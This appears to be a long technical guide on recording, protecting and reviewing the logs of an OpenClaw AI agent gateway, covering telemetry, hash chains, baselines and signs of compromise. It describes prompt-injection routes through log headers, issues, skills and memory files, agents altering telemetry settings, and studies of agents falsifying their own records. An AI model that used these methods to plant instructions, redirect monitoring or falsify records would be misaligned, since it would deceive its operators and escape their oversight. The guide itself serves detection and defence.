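  openclaw.model.call      request_bytes=81204
  openclaw.tool.execution  toolName=exec
  openclaw.exec            command_length=22  exit_code=0
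  openclaw.model.call      request_bytes=81977
```

The values are invented, but the span names come from OpenClaw's *Exported spans and diagnostic events*. The trace links the command to its run and shows how large each model request was. A sudden increase suggests the agent has just read something long, though the operator can't tell what it was.

Sampling can remove this evidence. The gateway exports every trace by default, but an example configuration in an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation sets the sampling rate, the share of traces exported, to 0.2. If an operator copies that configuration and an attack takes place in a single run, the chance that the gateway exports its trace is about 20%. A fifth of requests is enough to measure average speed, but an operator looking for rare events should keep every trace.

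Like the Prometheus metrics, exported usage data omits the session. To see which conversation caused a rise in spending, the operator can query the gateway with `openclaw gateway call sessions.usage`.

By default, OpenClaw's exports leave out message text, tool inputs and tool outputs. OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context* describes one setting, `diagnostics.otel.captureContent`, that adds them, along with tool definitions and the text of log entries. Even with this setting on, the export omits the model's internal reasoning and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

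The setting has no effect on the tool calls of some outside agent programs. When Codex or the Claude command-line tool runs the agent's tools, OpenClaw exports those calls without their content. An operator who relies on either program should check what records that program keeps.

### Unsettled names for AI telemetry

OpenTelemetry publishes "semantic conventions", agreed names for the spans and fields that programs produce. Shared names let an operator use the same search or alert for several products. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking an agent or workflow, and executing a tool, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model.

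These conventions are not final. Greptime (2026), which makes a telemetry database, reported in May that they were still in development and had no public date for a stable version. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, also describes as still in development.

The changes can break an alert. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that searches for the old field will stop matching when the gateway adopts the new one, and the operator may take the lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

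OpenClaw reduces this risk by keeping the old name unless the operator opts in to the latest conventions. It also exports many details under its own names, such as `openclaw.toolName`. Alerts for a single OpenClaw gateway can use those names, while a team that monitors several products may prefer the shared ones. In either case, the operator should send a test event after every upgrade to check that the alert still fires.

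### Whether to record content

Software makers differ on whether to export content. Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* describes a workflow tool that records only token counts, the model, response time, tool names and why the response ended, unless the operator asks for more. Anthropic's add-ins for Microsoft Office send prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses to any collector an organisation sets up.

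OpenClaw already stores content in its transcripts, so its operators mainly have to decide whether to keep a second copy where someone who takes over the host cannot reach it.

The best reason to keep content is that an injected instruction appears only there. In the GitHub example, the content would show that the instruction came from a stranger's issue and not from the developer. The operator could then search for other sessions in which the agent read the same issue.

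Recording the content of requests also helps detect misuse by insiders. If a colleague asks the agent to search another person's files, the ledger might show only that a file search took place, but the request itself would show whose files the colleague wanted.

The main argument against recording content is that it gives attackers another target. An agent that reads a configuration file may copy passwords into the tool result, and exporting that result then sends them to another system. The content may also include private messages from people who don't know the gateway records them, which in a group chat could be every member.

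Recording requests in full also takes more storage, because the gateway resends much of a conversation's history with each model call. Suppose a conversation contains 200 KB of text. A run with five tool calls, made one at a time, needs six model calls, so its recorded requests would take up about 1.2 MB. At 278 runs a day, that is about 334 MB a day, or 10 GB in 30 days. OpenClaw limits the size of captured content, so the real total could be much smaller, but the limit might also cut off an injected instruction near the end of a long page.

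The case for recording content is strongest when an agent reads text from strangers and can also run commands or send messages. For such an agent, metadata can show that a suspicious action took place, but often not why. The case is weaker for an agent that reads only material its operator controls, because prompt injection is less likely.

### Redaction, hashes, retention and access

Redaction removes known secrets from text and leaves the rest readable. It works well for detecting prompt injection because an injected instruction rarely looks like a password, so it stays in the log. The current version of OpenClaw always redacts logs and transcripts. According to its documentation, it keeps the first six and last four characters of any secret with 18 or more characters, and replaces shorter secrets with `***`. The remaining characters are often enough to identify which key the agent read,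 so the operator knows which one to replace.

Redaction only masks text that matches a known pattern, so it may miss a password in an ordinary sentence or an unfamiliar value in a configuration file. Operators can define their own patterns, but in logs and transcripts a custom list replaces the built-in one. An operator who adds a single pattern for a company token could stop OpenClaw from masking common types of key. The custom list should therefore include the default patterns too.

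A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from a piece of text. It lets an operator check whether the same text or recipient has appeared before without storing the original. The operator can use it to recognize a known malicious message, but only if every character is identical, and can't use it to read an instruction that nobody has seen before.

Hashes of short identifiers also offer limited privacy. OpenClaw's recipient codes depend on a secret key, but the key is stored in the same database as the codes, so anyone who can read the database can test guesses. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tests a million a second would try them all in under three hours.

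Short retention limits how much a thief can take at once, including secrets that redaction misses. But operators often discover intrusions late, when the records they need may already be gone. In the attack on LiteLLM's package, a 30-day record would not have reached back from October to the key's exposure in May. Operators can keep content for a few weeks and metadata for a year, since metadata is smaller and less revealing.

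Restricting access to recorded content keeps curious colleagues from reading it while leaving the full text available for an investigation. This is difficult within a single OpenClaw gateway because the `operator.read` permission covers logs, sessions and identity records, and is not designed to separate people who distrust one another. An outside collector can have its own access rules, but anyone who breaks into it can read whatever it stores.

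For a personal gateway, a reasonable starting point is to turn on message events and execution identity and copy the log file to another machine daily. The transcripts already contain the content, so exporting it would add another copy to protect.

A team whose agent reads outside email, web pages or issues has more reason to export its traces. It should send all of them to a separate system, with content capture and redaction turned on. Only two or three people should be able to read the content, and the system should delete it well before the metadata. Before relying on this setup, the team can have the agent read a harmless test page with a distinctive sentence near the end, then check that the sentence appears in the exported trace.

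## Keeping the records complete and trustworthy

Recording the right events helps only if the records are complete and accurate when the operator reads them. The gateway may never log an event, the entry may later be lost or altered, or an outsider may plant text in it. Between February and April 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed flaws related to each of these problems.

### Password guesses that left no log entry

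In February 2026, Oasis Security found that a website could take control of an OpenClaw gateway running on a visitor's computer. The gateway accepted connections only from the same machine, but a browser on that machine lets any web page open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a local program. A malicious page could therefore contact the gateway and guess its password.

OpenClaw limited failed logins but exempted local connections. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a lab test in which a web page used this exemption to make hundreds of login guesses a second, with failed attempts "not counted, not throttled, and not logged". After a correct guess, the gateway approved the page's code as a trusted device without asking the user. An attacker could then instruct the agent, read the gateway's logs and run commands on paired devices.

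An operator searching the log for failed logins would have found none, no matter how many guesses the page had made. The best remaining clue would have been an unfamiliar entry in the list of paired devices.

OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software flaws, lists three conditions for the attack: the gateway used a password, the password was guessable, and the user opened a malicious page. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.24. Version 2026.2.25 checks which website a browser connection comes from, limits failed password guesses from browsers, even those on the same machine, and no longer pairs browser connections silently. Vulnerability scanners may list the flaw by its number in the US government's vulnerability database, *CVE-2026-32025* (NVD, 2026).

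None of the three listed changes concerns logging. OpenClaw's *Gateway logging* now states that the gateway records the stage and cause of failed connections, but operators should confirm this by entering a wrong password. Anyone who ran an affected version with a password should review the paired devices, because an attacker's device might have kept its access after the upgrade.

Software also fails to log some events when nobody is attacking it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined the records that agent programs keep of their own runs. One of these programs, the coding agent SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. With one vendor's model, 19 of 28 saved records looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made. The researchers found the gaps only because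 a separate program had logged the traffic between SWE-agent and the model.

### Why a log on the gateway's own host is weak evidence

OpenClaw restricts access to its log file to the gateway's operating-system account. This keeps out other users of the machine, but an intruder who takes over the gateway gains that account's access. The agent's commands also run under this account by default, so an agent following injected instructions could change the log too.

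*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, distinguishes entries written before a compromise from those written after it. The operator can still rely on the earlier entries if they were copied off the host before the compromise. Nothing can guarantee that later entries are true, because the intruder controls the program that writes them. The operator should therefore copy entries off the host as soon as possible. Daily copying leaves up to a day's entries exposed, while continuous copying can reduce that to seconds.

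Two OpenClaw advisories from spring 2026 show why the operator must also protect the settings that control where records go. OpenClaw has an owner-only tool that lets an agent change the gateway's configuration. A guard was meant to stop the model from changing settings that only the operator should control, but it relied on a list of forbidden settings that developers updated by hand, and the list fell behind as they added new settings.

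GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) lists settings for sandboxing, plugins, gateway authentication and MCP servers that were unprotected until version 2026.4.20. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes further gaps, including in settings for command execution, credential forwarding and the addresses to which the gateway sends its telemetry. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, and the guard now rejects all others.

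To exploit either flaw, an attacker first had to get an instruction to a model that could use the owner's tool. Neither flaw allowed a stranger to log in, and neither advisory mentions a real attack. But if a model had changed the telemetry address, the gateway would have kept working normally while the operator's monitoring system received nothing.

The changes could survive a restart, and blocking new changes does not necessarily undo old ones, so an operator who ran an affected version should compare the current telemetry settings with a saved copy. The operator should also compare the log's own settings. When OpenClaw reloads its configuration automatically, a new log level or file path applies from the next entry, so there may be no restart to mark the change. If the log file is missing, the control panel shows an empty log, which an operator could mistake for a period without activity.

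### How outsiders can put text in a log

Logs often contain text that outsiders choose. A program that connects to a gateway sends headers such as `User-Agent` (the program's name) and `Origin` (the website the request comes from). Older versions of OpenClaw copied both into the log if the connection closed before login was complete. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the company's researchers could send almost 14,800 characters (roughly 2,500 English words) this way, and that OpenClaw did not filter them.

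This matters because people ask OpenClaw to diagnose its own faults. The text could reach the model in four steps:

1. A stranger connects to an exposed gateway without logging in and includes instructions in a header.
2. The gateway writes the header to its log.
3. Later, the operator asks the agent why something isn't working.
4. The agent reads the log, and the stranger's text becomes part of what the model considers when it decides what to do.

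The researchers tried this in a sandbox. Their agent read the planted text, warned them about a possible prompt injection and didn't act on it. Kerkhofs (2026) credits OpenClaw's guardrails for the refusal in *Log poisoning in AI agents*. The result is reassuring, but one company's proof of concept doesn't establish how other models would respond to better-disguised text.

GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.1 out of 10. An attack would work only if the gateway were reachable and a model read the log without detecting the trick. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13. Eye Security had suggested cleaning or removing the headers, limiting their length and keeping raw logs away from agents.

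The low score applies only to this flaw, not to planted log text in general. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which crafted requests exposed agents to misleading telemetry, leading them to compromise the computer systems they managed. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance.

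### Using a model to read logs safely

A model can save an operator hours of reading logs, but the operator should assume that any text in a log may contain instructions to the model. It is safest to run the model in a separate session with no tools, credentials or way to send messages. An injected instruction could still distort the model's summary, but it could not make the model run a command. The gateway's own agent is a poor choice because it has all three kinds of access and may be the agent under investigation.

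An ordinary program should prepare the log before a model reads it. The program can read each line as a JSON object, keep only the fields needed for the question, and shorten long values. To investigate failed connections, for example, the model may need only the time, address and cause. A header of 14,000 characters is suspicious for its length alone, so the program should report it to a person and leave its text out of the model's input.

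The program should also label each value with its source, such as "sent by an unknown client". The program must write these labels itself, because an attacker can write a false label into the text. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

A person should approve any action the model recommends and check its conclusions against the original entries. To test how well readers notice tampering, Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and showed readers the altered and original versions in separate sessions.

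| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The same models did much better at explaining what had gone wrong in a run, identifying the fault in 74% to 91% of cases. Newer models may be better at both tasks, but even an excellent reader can miss a careful alteration when it has nothing to compare the record with. Models are therefore useful for finding entries to investigate, but a model's assessment that a log looks complete is weak evidence that it is.

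### Sending records to an append-only account

The operator can protect records from an intruder on the gateway's host by sending copies to a separate account. The host's credential for that account should allow it to add records but not change or delete them. The account's administrator login should stay on another machine, because an intruder who found it on the host could delete the copies as well as the originals.

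Some storage services also offer write-once storage, which prevents deletion until a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage and a hash chain, explained below, sufficient for an organisation's internal audits. They recommend publishing proofs on a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party.

In a team, the person who runs the gateway should not also be able to delete its records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two US government security controls, one for separating duties and one for protecting audit information. Someone running a personal gateway can't divide the work between people but can still use separate logins.

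OpenClaw's documentation now gives the default log folder as `~/.openclaw/logs/`, although one page still lists `/tmp/openclaw/`. An upgrade does not move old files or redirect the collector, the program that copies the records, so a collector that watches the old folder may stop receiving entries. The command `openclaw logs` can identify the active file.

The collector may also copy secrets. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether the gateway masks secrets before writing to the log file. According to *Gateway logging*, the file contains raw entries, and OpenClaw masks secrets only when it displays or exports those entries. If so, a collector that reads the file directly would send unmasked secrets to the other account. *Gateway logging* also states that OpenClaw does not mask secrets in transcripts, so access to transcript copies needs to be restricted just as tightly.

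### How a hash chain reveals changes

Numbering the entries makes a missing one easy to notice. A hash chain also reveals changes to their contents. The collector calculates each entry's hash, a fixed-length code, from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every later one.

Suppose a log records the number of bytes in each outgoing message. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the number of bytes and keeps the last three digits. The first calculation uses zero as the previous code.

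| Entry | Bytes sent | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 31 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 9,431 | 31 × 120 + 9,431 = 13,151 | 151 |
| 3 | 85 | 31 × 151 + 85 = 4,766 | 766 |
| 4 | 240 | 31 × 766 + 240 = 23,986 | 986 |

After each entry, the collector sends the entry count and the latest code to the separate account, which now holds "4 entries, code 986".

Suppose an intruder later changes the second entry from 9,431 bytes to 94. The calculation becomes 31 × 120 + 94 = 3,814, which gives the code 814. The log still contains 151, so the check fails at entry 2.

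An intruder who controls the whole file could also replace the later codes. The chain would then run 120, 814, 319, 129 and look consistent. The operator can still detect the change because the last code, 129, doesn't match the 986 stored in the separate account.

The entry count matters too, because if someone deletes the last two entries, the remaining two still form a valid chain ending in 151. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for a biosecurity screening system, recommends keeping both the latest hash and the entry count elsewhere for this reason. The same administrator controlled that system's log and verifier, so the verifier could not detect a complete rewrite by someone with that access.

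The toy version has only 1,000 possible codes, so a forger could easily find a different entry with the same code. A real chain would use a standard function such as SHA-256, which makes this impractical.

Hash chains require little processing time or storage. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A gateway that records 3,300 events a day would need about 1.7 MB of extra storage daily. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms.

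The operator can also delete private messages after a few weeks and still verify the chain, if each entry contains a hash of the message instead of the message itself. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a gateway that authorises agents' actions from a separate host, similarly erases encrypted content but leaves the log's rows in place.

### Why a valid chain can contain false entries

A hash chain can show that someone altered an entry later, but not that the entry was true when the program wrote it. Suppose the gateway in the example sent 9,431 bytes but recorded 94 from the start. The codes would be 120, 814, 319 and 129, the separate account would hold 129, and every check would pass.

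Dai and colleagues made a coding agent falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records still passed the agent's hash chain check. The researchers detected all 28 falsifications by comparing the agent's records with a log kept outside the agent.

The researchers also tested the outside log on records they had not used to design their rules. In 84 runs with another vendor's model, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

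A second record can also reveal missing entries, which a valid chain cannot rule out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes verification, but the organisation's mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry before the log was signed, or a person may have used the account. The comparison doesn't show which of these happened, but it gives the investigator a specific email to examine.

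Operators should compare the agent's log with the mail server's records in both directions. An email that appears only on the server suggests a missing log entry, while one that appears only in the log suggests a false entry or a failed delivery. An OpenClaw operator can make similar comparisons with records from the host, the chat services and the model provider.

The second record covers only activity that passes through the system keeping it. In tests by Kodathala, when an agent's built-in tools stayed on, the model used them for a sensitive action and never contacted the outside gateway. A log on that gateway would not have recorded the action, so the operator should turn off any built-in tools that duplicate the ones the gateway monitors.

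### Clocks, gaps and silence

Comparing records from several systems requires accurate clocks. If a gateway's clock is two minutes slow, a message that arrives at 09:14 appears in its log at 09:12, apparently before the chat service received it. Most operating systems can set their clocks automatically over the network, and the operator should check that this is turned on for every host involved.

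Time zones can cause similar confusion. OpenClaw names its log files by the host's local date, so on a machine in Tokyo the file for 1 December begins at 15:00 UTC on 30 November. Converting everything to UTC is simplest, and `openclaw logs --utc` does this for displayed entries. The receiving system should also record when each entry arrives. If the gap between an entry's original timestamp and its arrival time grows, a clock is drifting or records are arriving late.

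The receiving system should raise an alert when a number is missing from the sequence. The collector has to assign the numbers before it sends the entries, because numbers assigned by the receiver would hide anything lost on the way. The sequence can't reveal events that the gateway failed to log or that the audit ledger lost before saving them.

Silence needs its own alert, and that alert must run on the receiving system because a stopped gateway can't report its own absence. Two regular signals work well together:

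- **A message from the collector every five minutes.** Three missed messages, or 15 minutes of silence, mean that the collector or its connection has failed.
- **A scheduled agent run every hour** that executes one harmless command. If its entries don't arrive, the gateway may have stopped recording even though the collector still works. These runs add only 96 rows a day to the audit ledger.

Logs, traces and copies of the audit ledger can each fail separately, so each needs its own alert. Records usually stop for ordinary reasons, such as a sleeping laptop, a network fault or an upgrade that moved the log file. The most worrying case is when the records stop but the gateway still passes its health checks. In that case, the operator should check the telemetry settings first, given the flaws that OpenClaw fixed in April.

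A sudden increase in log entries should also trigger an alert, because a burst can push out older log files. Shah and Kathrotia list flooding as a problem their audit design does not solve.

### Testing with harmless events

The only way to know that the whole logging setup works is to cause an event and look for its record. The operator should note the time of each test in advance so that nobody mistakes it for an attack.

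| Harmless event | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Enter one wrong password or token from the gateway's own machine, then one from another machine | Two failed connections in the log, each with a cause |
| Ask the agent to run a command that prints a distinctive phrase | A tool action in the ledger and the phrase in the transcript |
| Have the agent message a colleague who has agreed to help | An outgoing message in the ledger, if message events are on |
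| Have the agent print a fake key | No readable copy of the key in places where the operator expects masking |
| Stop the collector for 20 minutes | A silence alert, then the delayed entries with no missing numbers |
| Change one entry in a spare copy of the log | A failed check at that entry |

The password test needs both machines because, given what Oasis found, a test from another machine alone could have passed while local guesses went unrecorded. Testing locally from both a browser and the command line is also worthwhile, since the fix for failed guesses specifically covers browser connections.

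Operators should repeat these tests after every upgrade. If the chain check fails on the real log, they should leave both copies untouched for the investigation. They should also measure how long each test record takes to reach the separate account, because an intruder who takes over the host can still alter any entry that hasn't left it.

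## Reading the gateway's records for signs of compromise

Very few entries in a gateway's records are suspicious in themselves. A new device, a changed setting or a command at midnight could come from an intruder or from the operator's own team. To tell them apart, the operator needs a baseline, which describes the deployment's normal activity. The operator usually also needs a second record to explain entries that don't match the baseline.

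### Building a baseline

Two weeks is a reasonable minimum because it covers each weekday twice. A gateway with month-end jobs needs a month, which is also as far back as the audit ledger goes. The operator should pick a period with no leaked keys or unexplained logins. The example entries below are invented.

| What to write down | Where to find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Channel allowlists and transcripts | Two people |
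| Devices | `openclaw devices list` | One laptop, one phone |
| Channels | Settings, and message events in the ledger | Telegram only |
| Hours | Start times of runs in the ledger | 07:00 to 19:00 on weekdays, plus scheduled jobs |
| Tools | Tool actions in the ledger | `exec`, `read`, `edit` and a web reader |
| Destinations | Recipient codes in the ledger, addresses in transcripts | Three recipients, about 60 websites |
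| Token use | The gateway's usage data | 1.8 to 3.1 million on a weekday |
| Scheduled jobs | `openclaw automations list --all` | Hourly email summary, nightly memory clean-up |

The command `openclaw audit --kind tool_action --limit 500 --json` exports tool actions, newest first, in pages of up to 500 rows. The gateway writes two rows for each tool call, so 412 calls a day would produce 824 rows, and two weeks of records would fill 24 pages. A short script can fetch them.

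Some of these items are lists, such as devices and recipients, and others are quantities, such as tokens. A new name on a short list is easy to notice, but an intruder's activity can go unnoticed in a quantity that already varies by a million a day.

The operator can compare the two weeks to find out how often harmless new names appear. Suppose the agent visited 60 websites in the first week and 21 new ones in the second, but wrote to no new recipients. The operator can then expect about three new websites a day and shouldn't investigate each one, but new recipients are rare enough to check every time.

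The same comparison works for a single job. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* describes a command that lists how later runs of an agent differ from one reference run. An OpenClaw operator can do this by hand for a job that repeats the same work. If an email summary job normally reads the inbox and sends one message, a run that also edits a script is worth checking.

In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how Datadog, a monitoring software company, watches its own agents. They treat departures from a baseline as leads to investigate, not as evidence of an attack. They think a rise in token use or cost should trigger a security alert only if it comes with a policy violation or risky action.

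The operator should add a change to the baseline only after explaining it, and should keep the original baseline off the host. If the baseline updated automatically with each week's figures, a patient intruder's activity would gradually become part of it. An intruder who raised token use by 5% a week would more than triple it in six months, without any single week looking odd.

### When the baseline may include an intruder

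If an intruder was already using the gateway when the operator took the baseline, the intruder's phone is on the baseline device list and their scheduled job counts as normal. An operator with a concrete reason for suspicion, such as a gateway token in a public code repository, should investigate first, then rebuild the gateway with new credentials and take the baseline from that.

If the operator has no reason to trust the gateway's earlier state, they can ask whether each item should be there, not only whether it was there last week. Someone should recognise every device, job, plugin, sender and recipient and know what it is for. The best checks use something an intruder couldn't have edited, such as the phone itself, a backup of the settings from before the doubtful period, or a new installation of the same OpenClaw version on another machine, which shows the files and jobs that OpenClaw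 creates by itself. Items that nobody can explain stay out of the baseline, however old they are.

This works for devices and jobs because there are few of them. The example gateway makes 5,768 tool calls in two weeks, too many for anyone to vouch for each one, so the operator has to rely on ranges and accept that some of the calls may be an intruder's.

### Logins and device pairings

Operators can run `openclaw devices list` to see paired devices and pending requests. According to OpenClaw, each pending request includes the requested role and permissions. An unfamiliar device deserves attention the same day, because it may keep its access after the operator changes the gateway password.

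A new pairing request usually means someone has bought a phone or cleared their browser's stored data, which makes the control panel treat the same browser as a new device. The operator can ask the supposed owner when they made the request and compare the answer with the pairing time, preferably by phone or in person, since an intruder may be reading the chat channel. A new phone doesn't explain why a device that could only read chats is now requesting administrator access to the gateway.

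Logins with a shared token are harder to judge. The gateway log may show an unfamiliar network address, but a mobile network or VPN can give a legitimate user a new address every day. Operators can check whether the user was connected through that network at that minute. Execution identity doesn't help, because OpenClaw leaves runs from shared-token logins unattributed, even when they come from a paired device. To identify users reliably, operators have to give each person their own profile beforehand.

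### Configuration and permission changes

The operator should compare the current configuration file with a saved copy. According to OpenClaw, the changes most likely to have widened access are those to the addresses the gateway listens on (`gateway.bind`), its login settings (`gateway.auth`), the rules for direct messages and groups, plugins, and `tools.elevated`, which can let the agent run commands outside its sandbox. The operator should also check the telemetry settings, because changing them can stop records from reaching the operator's monitoring system.

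The `commands.ownerAllowFrom` setting lists the chat accounts that the gateway treats as its owners. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, someone on this list can normally ask the agent to inspect, change, run or remove any scheduled job on the gateway, whoever created it. Adding a stranger's account to the list can therefore give them lasting control without a new device or password.

Upgrades are the most common harmless cause of changes. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes several settings that `openclaw doctor --fix` moves or removes because newer versions no longer use them. The operator can check whether an update happened at the same time as a change by looking in the `update_runs` table. OpenClaw's *Database layout* says this table records the time of each update and the versions before and after it, and that its records are not automatically deleted. An update is a good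 explanation for a setting that has moved but kept its value, but a poor one for a gateway that has started listening to the whole network.

The log can help identify who changed the configuration file. OpenClaw's *fix(config): log config overwrite audits*, a code change, added a log entry for each time OpenClaw replaces an existing configuration file. An edit in an ordinary text editor wouldn't create this entry. If the file has changed and the log has no entry, the operator should find out who had access to the host. If there is an entry, the agent itself may have made the change, so the operator should check what it was doing just before.

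### New plugins, skills and scheduled jobs

Plugins, skills and jobs let an intruder come back after the operator changes the passwords. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, warns that third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to its memory.

The operator can check plugins and skills against a saved list of their files and hashes. A changed hash may only mean that someone installed an update, so the operator can download the same version on another machine and compare the files. If they match, the local copy hasn't been tampered with, but the published package may itself be malicious, as happened with LiteLLM.

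A transcript can make an attack look blocked when it succeeded. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill for Claude Code that sent a GitHub token to an attacker while the program was still preparing the skill's text for the model. The model then refused to run the skill, so the transcript showed a refusal, but the token had already been sent. When a model refuses a newly installed skill, the operator should still examine the skill's files.

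`openclaw automations list` shows scheduled jobs but leaves out disabled ones unless the operator adds `--all`. Jobs persist when the gateway restarts and when the conversation that created them is deleted. A new job may be a colleague's reminder or OpenClaw's own memory job, which runs at 03:00 by default and has the key `memory-core:memory-dreaming-promotion`. An intruder could give another job a similar name, so the operator should read the full definition with `openclaw automations get <jobId>`.

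An existing job can also change while its name and schedule stay the same, so the saved baseline should include each job's full definition and a copy of any script it runs. When a chat user with administrator rights manages jobs through the agent, the gateway writes an entry to its `cron: admin management` log. Operators should disable a suspicious job rather than delete it, since deletion can't be undone.

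Hooks and standing intents are also easy to overlook. Hooks are scripts that run when certain events occur, and OpenClaw's *CLI Reference* lists a command for them. A standing intent is a stored instruction that OpenClaw gives to the model when an incoming message matches its conditions, such as a keyword. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, an intent lasts 90 days by default and can take effect three times. It is stored in the agent's database, not in the list of scheduled jobs.

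### Unfamiliar senders and sessions

If message events are on, `openclaw audit --kind message` lists incoming and outgoing messages, with a code in place of each account or conversation. Adding a `--session` filter hides all of these messages, because their rows contain no session key. The operator can instead use the run identifier or the time to match a message to the agent's other activity.

A new code often means a colleague has changed phone numbers or started a new group. The transcript contains the account's real name, and a call to the colleague can confirm it. New sessions are even more common, because a scheduled job can start one each time it runs. If a job started the session, the job's history (`openclaw automations runs <jobId>`) should show a run at the same minute. A session that matches neither a job nor a known person is worth reading from its first message.

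When execution identity is on, `openclaw audit --run <id> --explain` shows the information the gateway has about who started a run. For a chat message, `unknown` means that the channel supplied no valid evidence of the sender, not that the gateway checked and approved them.

### Unusual tool calls

Investigators can find unusual calls in the ledger, then read the transcript to understand them. Calls the gateway refused are a good place to start because there are usually few of them, and `openclaw audit --kind tool_action --status blocked` lists them. The next things to check are tools missing from the baseline and runs at unusual hours.

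Changing the model can suddenly change how an agent uses its tools. A new model might read files with shell commands where the old one used the `read` tool, and the number of `exec` calls could double without any change in the work. The operator should check when the model changed, then check a few individual calls to see whether the request needed them. Reading a credential isn't always wrong either. Levine and colleagues note that an agent may need to pass one to an authorised tool to complete its task.

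OpenClaw now compresses some entries in the transcript database. An investigator who searches only the plain-text column would miss them and could wrongly conclude that the agent never ran a particular command. OpenClaw's own export includes both compressed and plain-text entries.

### Changes to memory and instruction files

OpenClaw loads certain files from the agent's workspace into the model's context, so a sentence planted in one of them can influence work unrelated to the conversation it came from. *Memory architecture* describes who is supposed to write each file.

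| File | Intended writer | Change to look into |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` and other instruction files | People only | Any change that nobody remembers making |
| `MEMORY.md`, `USER.md` | The nightly memory job, or the agent when its user asks | One with no matching nightly entry or request |
| `memory/YYYY-MM-DD.md` | The agent, as it works | Text that grants trust or gives orders |
| `DREAMS.md` | The nightly memory job | A missing or unreadable entry |

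These are rules for OpenClaw's own behaviour, and any other process that can edit the workspace can ignore them.

Most changes to `MEMORY.md` come from "dreaming", OpenClaw's nightly job that selects recent notes for long-term storage. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, the job saves the previous version of the file and writes a summary to `DREAMS.md`, with counts of the entries it added, merged and replaced. Each entry it promotes includes a reference to lines in a daily note. The operator can read that note, then find the conversation and see who supplied the information. An entry with no reference was added some other way, perhaps because a person asked the agent to remember something.

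OpenClaw also labels memory by origin and keeps files of untrusted origin out of the model's automatic context. It then logs a warning that the "memory provenance is untrusted". According to OpenClaw, `openclaw doctor` lists each such file with the time and session of its latest tracked write. That session may not be the one that caused the problem, because a later write replaces the record of an earlier one.

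The closest reading should go to lines that change whom the agent trusts, such as a new address for the owner, an exception to an approval rule, or an instruction to leave something out of reports. Version control such as git makes new lines easy to find, but the agent shouldn't have write access to the repository, or an injected instruction could make it alter the history too.

### Why order matters more than single events

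Suppose an agent reads a web page, reads a file of passwords and sends a message. Each action may be routine on its own, so an alert for every one would be useless. But if they happen in that order within one run, they may indicate a theft. The page could have contained instructions to fetch the passwords, and the message could have leaked them.

The same theft is impossible in most other orders. A message sent before the agent opened the password file can't contain what the agent read there, and a page the agent opened last can't have prompted the earlier actions. The ledger's start and end rows help establish the order. If the password file was already open when the page finished loading, that page didn't cause the agent to open it, although an earlier page might have.

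Levine and colleagues built one of their detections on this principle. It flags sessions in which a prompt appears to request the theft of data and a tool then returns credentials or certain personal information. They excluded ordinary email addresses because agents handle them all the time. A match doesn't prove that any data left the system. To show that, an investigator needs another event, such as a reply containing the data or a network request to an unauthorised address.

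An uncompromised agent can produce the same sequence. For example, it might read a shop's help page, retrieve the password for the shop and send a message to confirm an order. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the secret went where the task required. A later section covers automated rules for detecting such sequences and how often they are wrong.

### When the cause lies days before the harm

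Searching within a single run will miss an attack that uses the agent's memory to connect two runs. Patrick Walsh of IronCore Labs, a data security company, demonstrated this in tests on OpenClaw in April 2026 and published the results in August. His *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* describes an agent that read incoming email and sent its user an hourly summary.

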